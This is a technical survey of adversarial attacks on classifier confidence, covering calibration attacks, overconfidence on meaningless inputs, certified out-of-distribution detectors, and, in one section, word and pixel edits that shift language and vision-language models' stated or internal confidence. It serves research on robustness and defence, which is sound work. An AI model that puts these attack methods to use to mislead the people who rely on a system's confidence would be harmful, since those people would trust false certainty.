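Confidence is useful for sorting predictions if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv reversed that order without changing any predicted labels. Their attack raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in right ones. It takes a single gradient step, and if the label changes, it halves the step and tries again.

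To measure the damage, they sorted 50,000 ImageNet predictions by confidence. They computed the error rate among the k most confident predictions, for every k from 1 to 50,000, and averaged these error rates. The average is low if the wrong predictions have the lowest confidence. If e is the overall error rate, the worst possible average is e + e·log(1/e), which occurs when every wrong prediction has higher confidence than every right one. For a network that is wrong 22.3% of the time, that is about 56%.

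| Network | No perturbation | Up to 0.0005 per pixel | Up to 0.005 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Average of ten ResNet50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| EfficientNetB0 with adversarial training | 7.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% |

At the larger size, all four are close to the worst possible order. EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions are almost all wrong, although its overall accuracy is still 77.67%.

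Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has already perturbed. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that it gives no significant protection against their attack, but their figures are less clear. It roughly halved the damage at a perturbation size of 0.0005. It made no visible difference at 0.005, but at that size the attack had left both networks' confidence rankings so close to the worst possible order that no difference could have shown.

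The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a network that learns a separate output for rejecting doubtful inputs. In one version, the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the attack targeted that output, and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax probability.

One limitation of these results is that the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong, or have another good classifier to consult. Another is that some of the perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary image file. One brightness step is 0.0039, so saving the picture would round away a change of 0.0005. The changes of up to 0.005 averaged only 0.0026 for EfficientNetB0, because the attack often had to shorten its step to keep the label.

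### How far confidence rises

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also tested raising confidence regardless of whether the prediction is right. Their overconfidence attack minimizes 1 − f_k, where f_k is the model's confidence in its predicted class k, and discards any change that alters the label. They ran it with Square Attack on 500 test images per dataset, allowing changes of up to 0.05 per pixel (about 13 brightness steps). The datasets included GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and Caltech-101, which contains photographs of everyday objects and animals. The search ran for up to 1,000 rounds per image and stopped early once the confidence exceeded 0.99. They repeated the tests on three training runs each of ResNet-50 and ViT, an image classifier built from attention layers.

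| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Mean confidence, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.916 → 0.996 | 0.052 → 0.124 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.936 → 0.992 | 0.035 → 0.028 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.980 → 0.998 | 0.019 → 0.029 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.882 → 0.974 | 0.064 → 0.043 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.825 → 0.881 | 0.137 → 0.081 |
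| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.922 → 0.976 | 0.040 → 0.029 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell in four of the six cases, so by that measure the attack improved the networks. For example, the ResNet for Caltech-101 was right 96.6% of the time but had a mean confidence of 0.936, so it was underconfident by 0.030. The attack raised the mean to 0.992, which made it overconfident by 0.026. The ECE measures the size of each gap, not its direction, so it fell slightly. The ResNet for CIFAR-100 was wrong more often and was already overconfident. When nearly every confidence is close to 1, the ECE is roughly the error rate, which was 0.119 for that network.

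A low ECE can also hide high confidence in wrong predictions. The ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 is 0.996. Even if every correct prediction had a confidence of exactly 1, the wrong ones would have to average about 0.97, so confidence does little to distinguish them from correct ones.

Confidence can rise by more on a single image than it does on average. For the ResNets, at least half of the images took only one query (one run of the network), probably because their confidence was already above 0.99. The average rise of 0.080 on CIFAR-100 therefore comes mostly from the remaining images.

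Obadinma and colleagues also tried a gradient search, which uses the network's weights and should be the stronger method. With the same limit of 0.05 per pixel, it raised the ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 to only 0.951, while a cruder search reached 0.996. They attribute the lower figure to the changes they made to protect the label, which make the search discard many of its most effective steps. The search also ran for only ten steps. Someone who had tried only the gradient search might have concluded that the network's confidence was fairly hard to raise.

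Other researchers have applied the idea to different kinds of networks. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends calibration attacks to graph neural networks, which take linked items as input, such as papers that cite each other. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacks a small Bayesian neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Such a network keeps a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, which should make its uncertainty estimates more trustworthy, but small perturbations still shifted them substantially.

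### Raising confidence is harder than lowering it

To compare the two directions, Obadinma and colleagues took images whose confidence was within 0.01 of 0.80 or 0.90 and counted the queries needed to change that confidence by 0.10. The average query counts on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

| Network | Starting confidence | Queries to raise it by 0.10 | Queries to lower it by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
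| ResNet | 0.80 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| ResNet | 0.90 | 36.5 | 8.5 |
| ViT | 0.80 | 55.8 | 8.8 |
| ViT | 0.90 | 883.7 | 20.0 |

Much of this is because softmax flattens near 1, so the same rise in confidence takes a larger change in the log-odds. Going from 0.80 up to 0.90 takes a change of 0.81, while going down to 0.70 takes 0.54. The ratio is 1.5, the same as the ResNet's ratio of queries. From 0.90, going down to 0.80 takes 0.81. Going up to 1.00 would take an infinite change, but the search stops at about 0.99, which takes 2.40. That is 3.0 times the change needed to go down, but the ResNet needed 4.3 times as many queries.

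The difference for the ViT is far larger than log-odds can explain. Its confidence rose from 0.90 to only 0.971 on average, so many searches must have used up their 1,000 rounds without success. Either the ViT's confidence is harder to change near the top, or Square Attack is a poor way to raise it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Maximizing the log-odds instead of the probability would not change Square Attack, because it only compares the new score with the old one, and both scales rank the two scores the same way. Gradient ascent with steps of fixed size would also take the same path, since the slope of the probability is the slope of the log-odds multiplied by f_j(1 − f_j), which is positive. The scale starts to matter when f_j is so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the slope of the probability to zero.

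### Detecting an attack

Perturbations often leave traces in the image or in a network's inner layers, and detectors learn to recognize these traces from examples. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on a ResNet for CIFAR-100. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one; guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Square Attack that changes labels | Square Attack that raises confidence | Gradient attack that raises confidence |
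|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1% | 63.9% | 88.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 78.1% | 96.7% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 52.3% | 94.2% |

SpectralDefense, which looks for unusual frequencies in the image, did no better than guessing against the overconfidence version of Square Attack. But this result probably overstates how hard the attack is to detect. If the attack stopped after one query on half of the images, many of the supposedly attacked images had hardly changed, which left little to detect. The gradient attack was much easier to detect, although it raised confidence less.

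None of these attacks was designed to avoid the detectors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) warns that detectors which seem effective against a fixed attack often fail once the attacker knows how they work. The percentages for the gradient attack are therefore probably optimistic too.

### Defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences mainly against a combined attack that raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in right ones. Without a defence, this attack raised a ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 from 0.052 to 0.606. With temperature scaling, the standard way to correct calibration, it was 0.643. Adversarial training reduced the ECE under attack to 0.431, but lowered accuracy from 0.881 to 0.790. A version that trains on calibration attacks reduced the ECE less, to 0.504, but kept accuracy at 0.842.

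Compression scaling, their own method, did best there, with an ECE of 0.218. It divides the confidence range into 15 equal bins and squeezes all confidences into the top three or four. This works because most predictions are right and should have high confidence. It does not defend against reachability examples, because it never lowers a confidence that an attack has raised.

Three networks from a public ranking of robust classifiers changed least under attack. Their expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.137–0.190 to 0.209–0.248. Their confidence may be harder to change, but they were already badly calibrated before the attack and classified at most 69% of the images correctly.

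Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, take a more direct approach. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right class high confidence everywhere in the norm ball. They instead teach it to lose confidence as the perturbation grows, so that a simple threshold can reject perturbed images. During training, they search the ball for the input with the highest probability for any wrong class. For a perturbation δ in a ball of radius r, the network then learns to output a mixture: a weight λ on the correct answer, and the remaining weight spread equally over all classes, where

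λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/r)^10

λ is 1 at the original image. It falls to 0.35 a tenth of the way to the edge of the ball, which gives the correct class a target of 0.41 when there are ten classes. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.001, so the target is almost the same for every class.

In the tests, the threshold rejected at most 1% of the correctly classified clean images. The table gives the error rate among accepted images when each image has the worst perturbation that any run of seven attacks found for it. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Both methods used only L∞ perturbations of up to 0.03 in training.

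| Dataset and perturbation | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ up to 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L2 up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The method helped most against perturbations that the network had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training at the perturbation size used in training, and it failed almost completely at twice that size.

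Even the good results depended on how well the attacks searched. On SVHN, the best single attack run against Stutz and colleagues' network produced an error rate of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all 84 runs combined. The gap was smaller for a network with ordinary adversarial training, at 52.1% compared with 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues interpret the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack, but it could equally mean that 84 runs were too few.

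A later test supports the second reading. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) retrained these networks and attacked them with a method that tries a range of step sizes. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that withstood the kind of attack used in training fell from 43.7% to 27.7%. For other kinds of attack it fell from 38.2% to 8.8%, and on SVHN from 62.3% to 9.1%. On handwritten digits it fell less, from 85.3% to 75.5%. The training method makes the network's output almost flat over much of the ball, which may be why the earlier searches stalled. Much of the apparent protection came from weak searches, and a stronger attack might lower the 2023 figures further.

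### Language models and word edits

Text has no pixel values, so researchers replace the norm ball with a set of allowed edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym or introducing a typing error, and usually require the edited text to stay close to the original meaning. This set is finite but large. There are about 1.16 million ways to replace up to three words in a 20-word question if each word has ten synonyms. Running the model on all the resulting texts would find the exact highest reachable confidence if the model always gave the same answer to the same text, but in practice researchers try far fewer.

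People also often ask a language model to write its confidence next to its answer, as in "B, 80%". This number is part of the generated text, not a class probability from a softmax layer, and it need not vary smoothly with the input. The bounds based on slopes therefore don't apply, and a search has no gradient to follow.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for edits that lower a model's stated confidence. One method deletes each word in turn to measure how much the stated confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms, as long as the question stays similar enough to the original. Another method also uses typing errors. They tested medical questions, questions based on common misconceptions, and multi-step reasoning questions, mostly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with checks on two larger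 models.

The attacks lowered the average stated confidence by up to 30% and often also changed the answer. Common defences mostly failed or made matters worse. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. One could use the same search to look for edits that raise the stated confidence, but these results don't show how far it would rise. Models often state a high confidence to begin with, which leaves less room to raise it than to lower it.

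Stated confidence can also guide other searches. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) replaces words to make a language model answer wrongly, and uses the model's stated confidence to decide which replacements to keep. This method outperformed earlier word-replacement methods that used only the model's answers.

The clearest evidence that perturbations can raise confidence in models that produce text comes from changes to images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied four models that answer questions about pictures. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and required the written answer to stay the same, character for character. Their main results concern confidence read from inside the model, such as the probability of the answer's words or the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal state.

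On unaltered pictures, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 72% to 83% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of questions. An attack that used knowledge of which answers were right lowered this share to 9% or less. A version without that knowledge treated confident answers as right and the rest as wrong. On the two of seven confidence measures where it was tested, it lowered the share to between 26% and 46%, which is still worse than guessing.

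Keeping the answer fixed constrains only which word fragment is most probable at each position, so the attack might have worked by shifting probability among the alternatives. To check this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also kept the model's full set of probabilities close to the original at every position in the answer, and about 62% of the effect remained.

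## High confidence on inputs that belong to no class

It is hard to say how much a person would expect a classifier's confidence to vary around a picture of a cat, but television static is an easier case. A network trained to recognize only cats, dogs and foxes should not give static a high probability of being any of them. With m classes, the least confident output gives each class a probability of 1/m, or 0.10 with ten classes.

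An outside image is one that belongs to none of the network's classes, which researchers call "out-of-distribution". People expect the network's confidence on such an image to be low, not merely to rise only a little when the image is perturbed. They expect this at any radius, as long as the perturbed image still shows none of the classes.

### Static, patterns and nearly black images

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a test of classifiers on random noise. Each digit classifier received 10,000 inputs, with the value of each of the 784 pixels drawn independently from a normal distribution. Any class probability above 0.5 counted as an error. A classifier of small photographs was tested the same way on 1,000 inputs.

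| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Linear classifier with softmax, digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Radial basis function network, digits | 0% | – |

A radial basis function network responds only to inputs close to its stored points, so it does not respond to noise. The noise was also unusually strong. With a standard deviation of 1, only about a third of its values fall between 0 and 1, so most of these inputs were far outside the range of valid images.

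Training a deep network on such noise reduced its error rate on the noise to zero without harming its accuracy on digits. But the network still made errors after the noise was moved one small step along the gradient.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for meaningless images whose pixel values stay within the valid range. Their evolutionary algorithm altered images at random and kept those with the highest class probabilities. For a digit classifier, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, though the images looked nothing like digits. For AlexNet, an early classifier of ImageNet photographs, the median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations when each pixel evolved separately, but 88.11% after 5,000 generations when the algorithm evolved regular patterns.

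*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these experiments on newer networks and added a simpler search. The search starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random number, and keeps each change that raises the target class's probability. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.02% for ResNet-50 with 1.25% of the pixels changed, and 99.61% for the transformer ViT-B/16 with 3.62% changed.

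Retraining with an extra class for images that belong to none of the original classes helped little. On ResNet-50, it cut the median confidence that one of the older attacks reached from 79.51% to 2.60%, but Gupta and colleagues' search still reached 99.72% when they allowed it three times as many attempts.

ViT-B/16 was the easiest of their networks to fool, although *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) cites earlier observations that transformers are less prone to overconfidence on out-of-distribution images. Both findings can be true, because a network may have low confidence on most out-of-distribution images that people collect and still have many high-confidence inputs that a search can find.

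Some of these inputs often fail after compression or cropping. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests almost empty images on CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match. In one setting, the images succeeded for 93.8% of their targets, but for only 14.1% after ordinary JPEG compression and 4.7% after cropping to 90%. CLIP's similarity scores are not class probabilities, so these results are only weak evidence of how well images like those of Gupta and colleagues would survive the same changes.

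None of these searches were restricted to a small norm ball, so they show that valid images with misplaced confidence exist, but not how close such images are to a given image.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high confidence on some meaningless inputs is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks. For almost every input, the probability of some class approaches 1 as the input is multiplied by a growing number.

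The proof has three steps:

1. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region every ReLU is either on or off, so the scores are linear functions of the input.
2. The inputs αx form a ray. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
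3. In that last region, each score has the form z_k = αs_k + a_k. The class with the largest slope s_k pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

A network with two inputs and two classes shows the effect. Its hidden neurons compute

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and its log-odds for "cat" are 0.5 + 2y₁ − y₂. At x = (0.6, 0.4) they are 0.3. Along the ray they are 0.5 − 0.2α until α reaches 2, where the first ReLU turns on. From there they are 1.8α − 3.5.

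| α | Log-odds of "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.976 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 0.999 |

The theorem holds for "almost every" x because two classes can tie for the largest slope along a few exceptional rays. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, but the small network violates it. When x₁ < x₂ < 0, both ReLUs stay off for every α, and the probability of "cat" stays at 0.62. A deep network can behave the same way in any direction that turns off an entire layer.

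The theorem covers leaky ReLUs, convolutions, pooling and residual connections, but not every modern architecture. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a final normalization layer bounds the inputs to the output layer. This also bounds the scores, so they can't grow forever with α. But the bound may still allow a confidence of 0.999. Gupta and colleagues easily fooled ViT-B/16, which has a final normalization layer.

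Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by 10 only means that α has to be about ten times as large. Replacing confidence with another measure of uncertainty doesn't help either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several such measures also settle at fixed values far from the data, even when they combine the outputs of several ReLU networks. It also shows that the class probabilities become less sensitive to small perturbations as inputs move away from the data. Confidence there is unjustified but also hard to change, so there may be no reachability example nearby.

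### From unlimited scaling to a small ball

The theorem gives no information about the peak probability M_j(r) for a small r. If both inputs of the two-input network must stay between 0 and 1, x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 2, so the first ReLU never turns on. The probability of "cat" then can't exceed 0.62, although it approaches 1 outside that range.

Hein and colleagues also measured the scaling factor α at which real networks reached 99.9% confidence. For uniformly random images, the median α was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN). They then set every pixel value above 1 back to 1, which made the images valid again. At α = 8.1, this turns about 88% of the values into 1s, leaving a mostly white picture with darker specks. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images had a confidence above 95%, though they were still far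 from the original noise.

To study smaller changes, they took blurred noise and used projected gradient ascent to raise its confidence within an L∞ radius of 0.3. This allows large, visible changes of up to about 77 brightness steps per pixel, but the results still look like noise. They compared three networks. The first had ordinary training. The second was also trained to give noise equal probabilities for all classes. The third was trained with a method called ACET to do the same for the most confident perturbed noise that a search could find.

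| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.463 → 1.000 | 0.100 → 0.102 | 0.100 → 0.162 |
| SVHN | 0.720 → 1.000 | 0.100 → 0.946 | 0.100 → 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 → 1.000 | 0.100 → 0.985 | 0.100 → 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.614 → 1.000 | 0.010 → 0.985 | 0.010 → 0.013 |

The figures are mean confidences before and after the search. The middle column has some of the clearest reachability examples in the literature. On CIFAR-10, a network gives the lowest possible confidence on one noise patch and almost full confidence on another within the ball.

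ACET hardly affected accuracy, but it worked much better on noise than on photographs. The CIFAR-10 network gave unperturbed CIFAR-100 images a mean confidence of 0.764 with both ordinary training and ACET. Some of this confidence may be reasonable, because CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks.

The low figures for perturbed noise depend on how good the search was, as do the results of Stutz and colleagues in the previous section.

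### Limits with a proof

A certificate removes the dependence on the search. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built the first one for outside images. Their method, CCU, estimates two densities at every input. One density, q_in, describes how common such inputs are among images of the known classes, and the other, q_out, how common they are among images in general. If c_j is the probability of class j according to an ordinary classifier, the final probability is

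f_j = (c_j · q_in + q_out/m) / (q_in + q_out)

The final class probabilities are close to the classifier's output when q_in is much larger than q_out, and close to 1/m when q_out is much larger. Since c_j can't exceed 1, the ratio of the densities limits the confidence regardless of the classifier's output. With ten classes and q_in at 1% of q_out, no class can have a probability above 0.109.

Both densities are sums of bell-shaped curves. Meinke and Hein make the curves in q_out wider than those in q_in, so q_in falls faster than q_out far from the data and every class probability approaches 1/m. To get an upper limit on f_j in a whole ball of radius R, they assume the worst case, in which every centre of q_in is closer by R and every centre of q_out is farther away by R.

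They took 200 images of uniform noise and found, around each, the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/m. They then searched those balls for inputs that gave other networks high confidence. On all five datasets, an ordinary network's confidence rose above its median on real test images somewhere in every ball. The choice of balls favoured CCU, but a good alternative should still have passed. ACET came close, failing on at most 3.5% of the images.

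CCU raised the error rate slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% to 5.8%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%. Its main weakness is that its guarantees cover balls defined by a distance that gives extra weight to changes in directions in which real images vary little. An L∞ ball allows many such changes. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that CCU's guarantees become vacuous for the L∞ balls they tested.

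Their own method, GOOD, applies interval bound propagation to the differences between scores. If u_jk is a proven upper limit on z_j − z_k in the ball, then

M_j(r) ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠j} exp(−u_jk))

For instance, if class j's logit can't exceed any of its nine rivals' logits by more than 1, its probability can't exceed 0.23. During training, GOOD lowers these limits around a large collection of images from outside the dataset. One CIFAR-10 network provably gives no class more than 22.7% confidence anywhere within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee.

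Some of the outside images used with CIFAR-10 showed cats, dogs and other CIFAR-10 classes. When training pushed the limit down around every outside image, the network could meet the training goal only by also losing confidence on real members of those classes. A variant therefore enforces the limit only on the 80% of outside images for which it is easiest to meet.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, separated the certificate from the classifier. Their method, ProoD, adds a small network, the discriminator, which outputs the probability d(x) that an image belongs to one of the known classes. The final class probability is

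f_j(x) = c_j(x) · d(x) + (1 − d(x))/m

If the discriminator provably stays below D in the ball, then M_j(r) is at most 1/m + D(m − 1)/m. With ten classes and D = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, so the classifier can be any network. ProoD also solves the scaling problem. All weights in the discriminator's output layer are negative, so as the last hidden neurons grow along a ray, d falls towards 0 and the confidence falls towards 1/m. This fails only if those neurons stop growing, which did not happen in any case the researchers checked.

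Keeping ordinary performance weakens the certificate. The discriminator scores real members of the known classes too low, so Meinke and colleagues add a constant to its log-odds. On CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. An upper limit of 0.05 on D then becomes 0.51, and the limit on the class probability rises from 0.145 to 0.56.

### How strong the certificates are

Both papers measure success with an AUC, here the chance that a random image from the known classes has higher confidence than a random outside image. The AUC after a search uses the highest confidence found in the ball around each outside image, while the guaranteed AUC uses a proven upper limit on the confidence in that ball. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two.

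| Method and known classes | Outside images | L∞ radius | Accuracy | AUC, no perturbation | AUC after search | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| GOOD, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| GOOD (80% variant), CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
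| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.01 | 77.2% | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| ProoD, nine kinds of animals from ImageNet | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| ProoD, nine kinds of animals from ImageNet | Cars | 0.01 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The result for SVHN is excellent, partly because house numbers look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, some guarantees are worse than guessing, but they still improve on Outlier Exposure, a standard method that trains for low confidence on unperturbed outside images. For both datasets, Outlier Exposure's AUC on SVHN images fell to 0.0% after a search.

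ProoD was about as accurate as Outlier Exposure, but GOOD performed worse. On CIFAR-10, its AUC for unperturbed CIFAR-100 images was 85.6%, compared with 92.4% for Outlier Exposure, and enforcing the limit on every outside image reduced it to 70.0%. GOOD also needs a fairly shallow network to keep the interval bounds tight, which limits its accuracy.

Inputs that resemble the known classes remain difficult even for digit classifiers. GOOD, which saw no letters in training, reduced the mean confidence on handwritten letters to 27.1%, compared with 91.5% for ordinary training. But at a radius of 0.3, the guaranteed AUC for letters was only 3.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that people can't tell some letters, such as "l" and "i", from digits either, so a perfect score shouldn't be the goal.

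ACET's results show why a proof of robustness is worth having. When Bitterwolf and colleagues searched within a radius of 0.01 around SVHN images, ACET's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 96.6% to 88.0%. In the same kind of test in 2021, with a stronger search, it fell from 99.3% to 4.6%. The 2021 network had a different architecture and different outside training images, so the search may not explain all of the larger drop. But Meinke and colleagues report that the pre-trained models from an earlier paper, which had claimed much greater robustness for ACET, did even worse. For ProoD, they prove that no search could lower the AUC by more than 1.4 points beyond the drop already found.

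An AUC can also make a detector look better than it is in use, because it averages over all thresholds and a user has to choose one. Meinke and colleagues found that, at a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the known classes, neither ProoD nor any other method of the time could give a useful guarantee on how many perturbed outside images would also pass. ProoD's guarantee doesn't cover the cat picture from earlier sections either. ProoD limits confidence only where its discriminator gives a low probability that the input comes from the known classes, and it should not do so for an ordinary picture of a cat.

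### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores each input, often from the class probabilities, and rejects those that score too low. Newer work on unfamiliar inputs mostly measures resistance to particular attacks. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) still describe state-of-the-art detectors as highly susceptible to attack in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*.

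Two of the detectors that Stoica and colleagues discuss use small perturbations themselves. ODIN moves each input in the direction that raises its confidence, because images from the known classes tend to gain more than images from outside those classes. PRO lowers the confidence instead and checks for large drops, which are more common for outside images. Stoica and colleagues found that each method resists attacks that move the score in one direction but not attacks that move it in the other.

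Their own method, ROSS, adds random noise to several copies of the input, scores each copy, and computes the median score and the typical distance of the scores from it. An input with a high median gets a bonus, which is larger if the scores hardly vary. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and no attack, using only the variation gave an average AUC of 70.5% across six outside datasets, compared with 83.7% using only the median. This suggests that confidence-based scores vary more around outside images than around images of known classes, at least under random noise.

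Under attack, ROSS scored up to 40 AUC points higher than earlier methods. This large gain was measured with attacks rather than proven. Adding more noise improved resistance but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

Training against attacks also helps if the attacks include inputs from outside the known classes. *HALO* (2025) uses a small two-dimensional problem, in which perfect robust detection is possible, to argue that adversarial training for correct labels is not enough and that the network must also be trained on perturbed outside inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise defends against attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but does not need a large extra collection of outside images.

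Even a detector designed to withstand attacks can lose much of its accuracy. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector on one CIFAR-10 class and tests whether it recognizes the other nine as unfamiliar. The detector's average AUC was 87.4% without an attack, 85.6% under an attack that had no access to the weights, and 69.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

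## What people expect a small change to do

The definition of a reachability example depends on people's expectations, which are less clear for ordinary pictures than for television static. *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* states only that "it is possible that human may expect the unreachability" of the higher probability. The paper doesn't specify who this person is, whether they see the altered image, or how they form an expectation.

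### Three readings

The condition could mean any of three things, and each needs a different test:

- An image that looks the same should get the same probability. To test this, show people both images and ask whether they can tell them apart.
- A change that adds no evidence for a class should not add confidence in it. To test this, compare how people label the original image with how they label the altered one.
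- People would name a ceiling for the probability if someone asked them. To test this, ask them.

The rule about appearance can't be satisfied strictly. Someone could fade a "3" into an "8" over 1,000 steps, each too small to see. If each image had to get the same probabilities as the next, the "3" and the "8" would get the same probabilities too. The rule can only limit how fast a probability changes, and people's eyesight doesn't determine what that limit should be.

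Suppose that 60 of 100 people read a blurred digit as "8" and the rest read it as "3", and that a network gives "8" a probability of 0.60. Someone then darkens a few pixels, a change that is visible when the two images are side by side. Now 75 of 100 people read the digit as "8", and the network's probability for "8" rises to 0.95.

The rule about appearance doesn't apply, because the images look different. The evidence justified a rise to about 0.75, but not the further rise to 0.95. Someone who thinks a few dark pixels hardly matter might put the ceiling at 0.70 and be surprised by 0.95, while someone who has read about adversarial examples might put it at 0.99 and not be surprised.

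The evidence rule is the easiest to turn into a formula. Let h_j(x) be the share of people who assign class j to image x. A perturbed image then counts as a reachability example if

f_j(x̂) − f_j(x) ≥ h_j(x̂) − h_j(x) + ε

For the blurred digit, this holds for any ε up to 0.20. If people label both images the same way, the h terms cancel and the original inequality remains. Using the original inequality therefore means assuming that small perturbations don't change how people label an image.

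### Small changes can affect people too

That assumption is not always correct. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues gave each of ten networks a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then designed perturbations to fool all ten at once. The perturbations were visible, changing colour values by 32 of 255 brightness steps. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

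Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. The perturbations might simply have degraded the images, so Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane a cat or a dog after a perturbation had pushed it towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time.

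Elsayed and colleagues believed these perturbations would generally not fool people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a small effect even without a time limit. People confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases with the perturbation and in 8.9% with a flipped version of it, though the perturbation may just have covered important parts of the animals.

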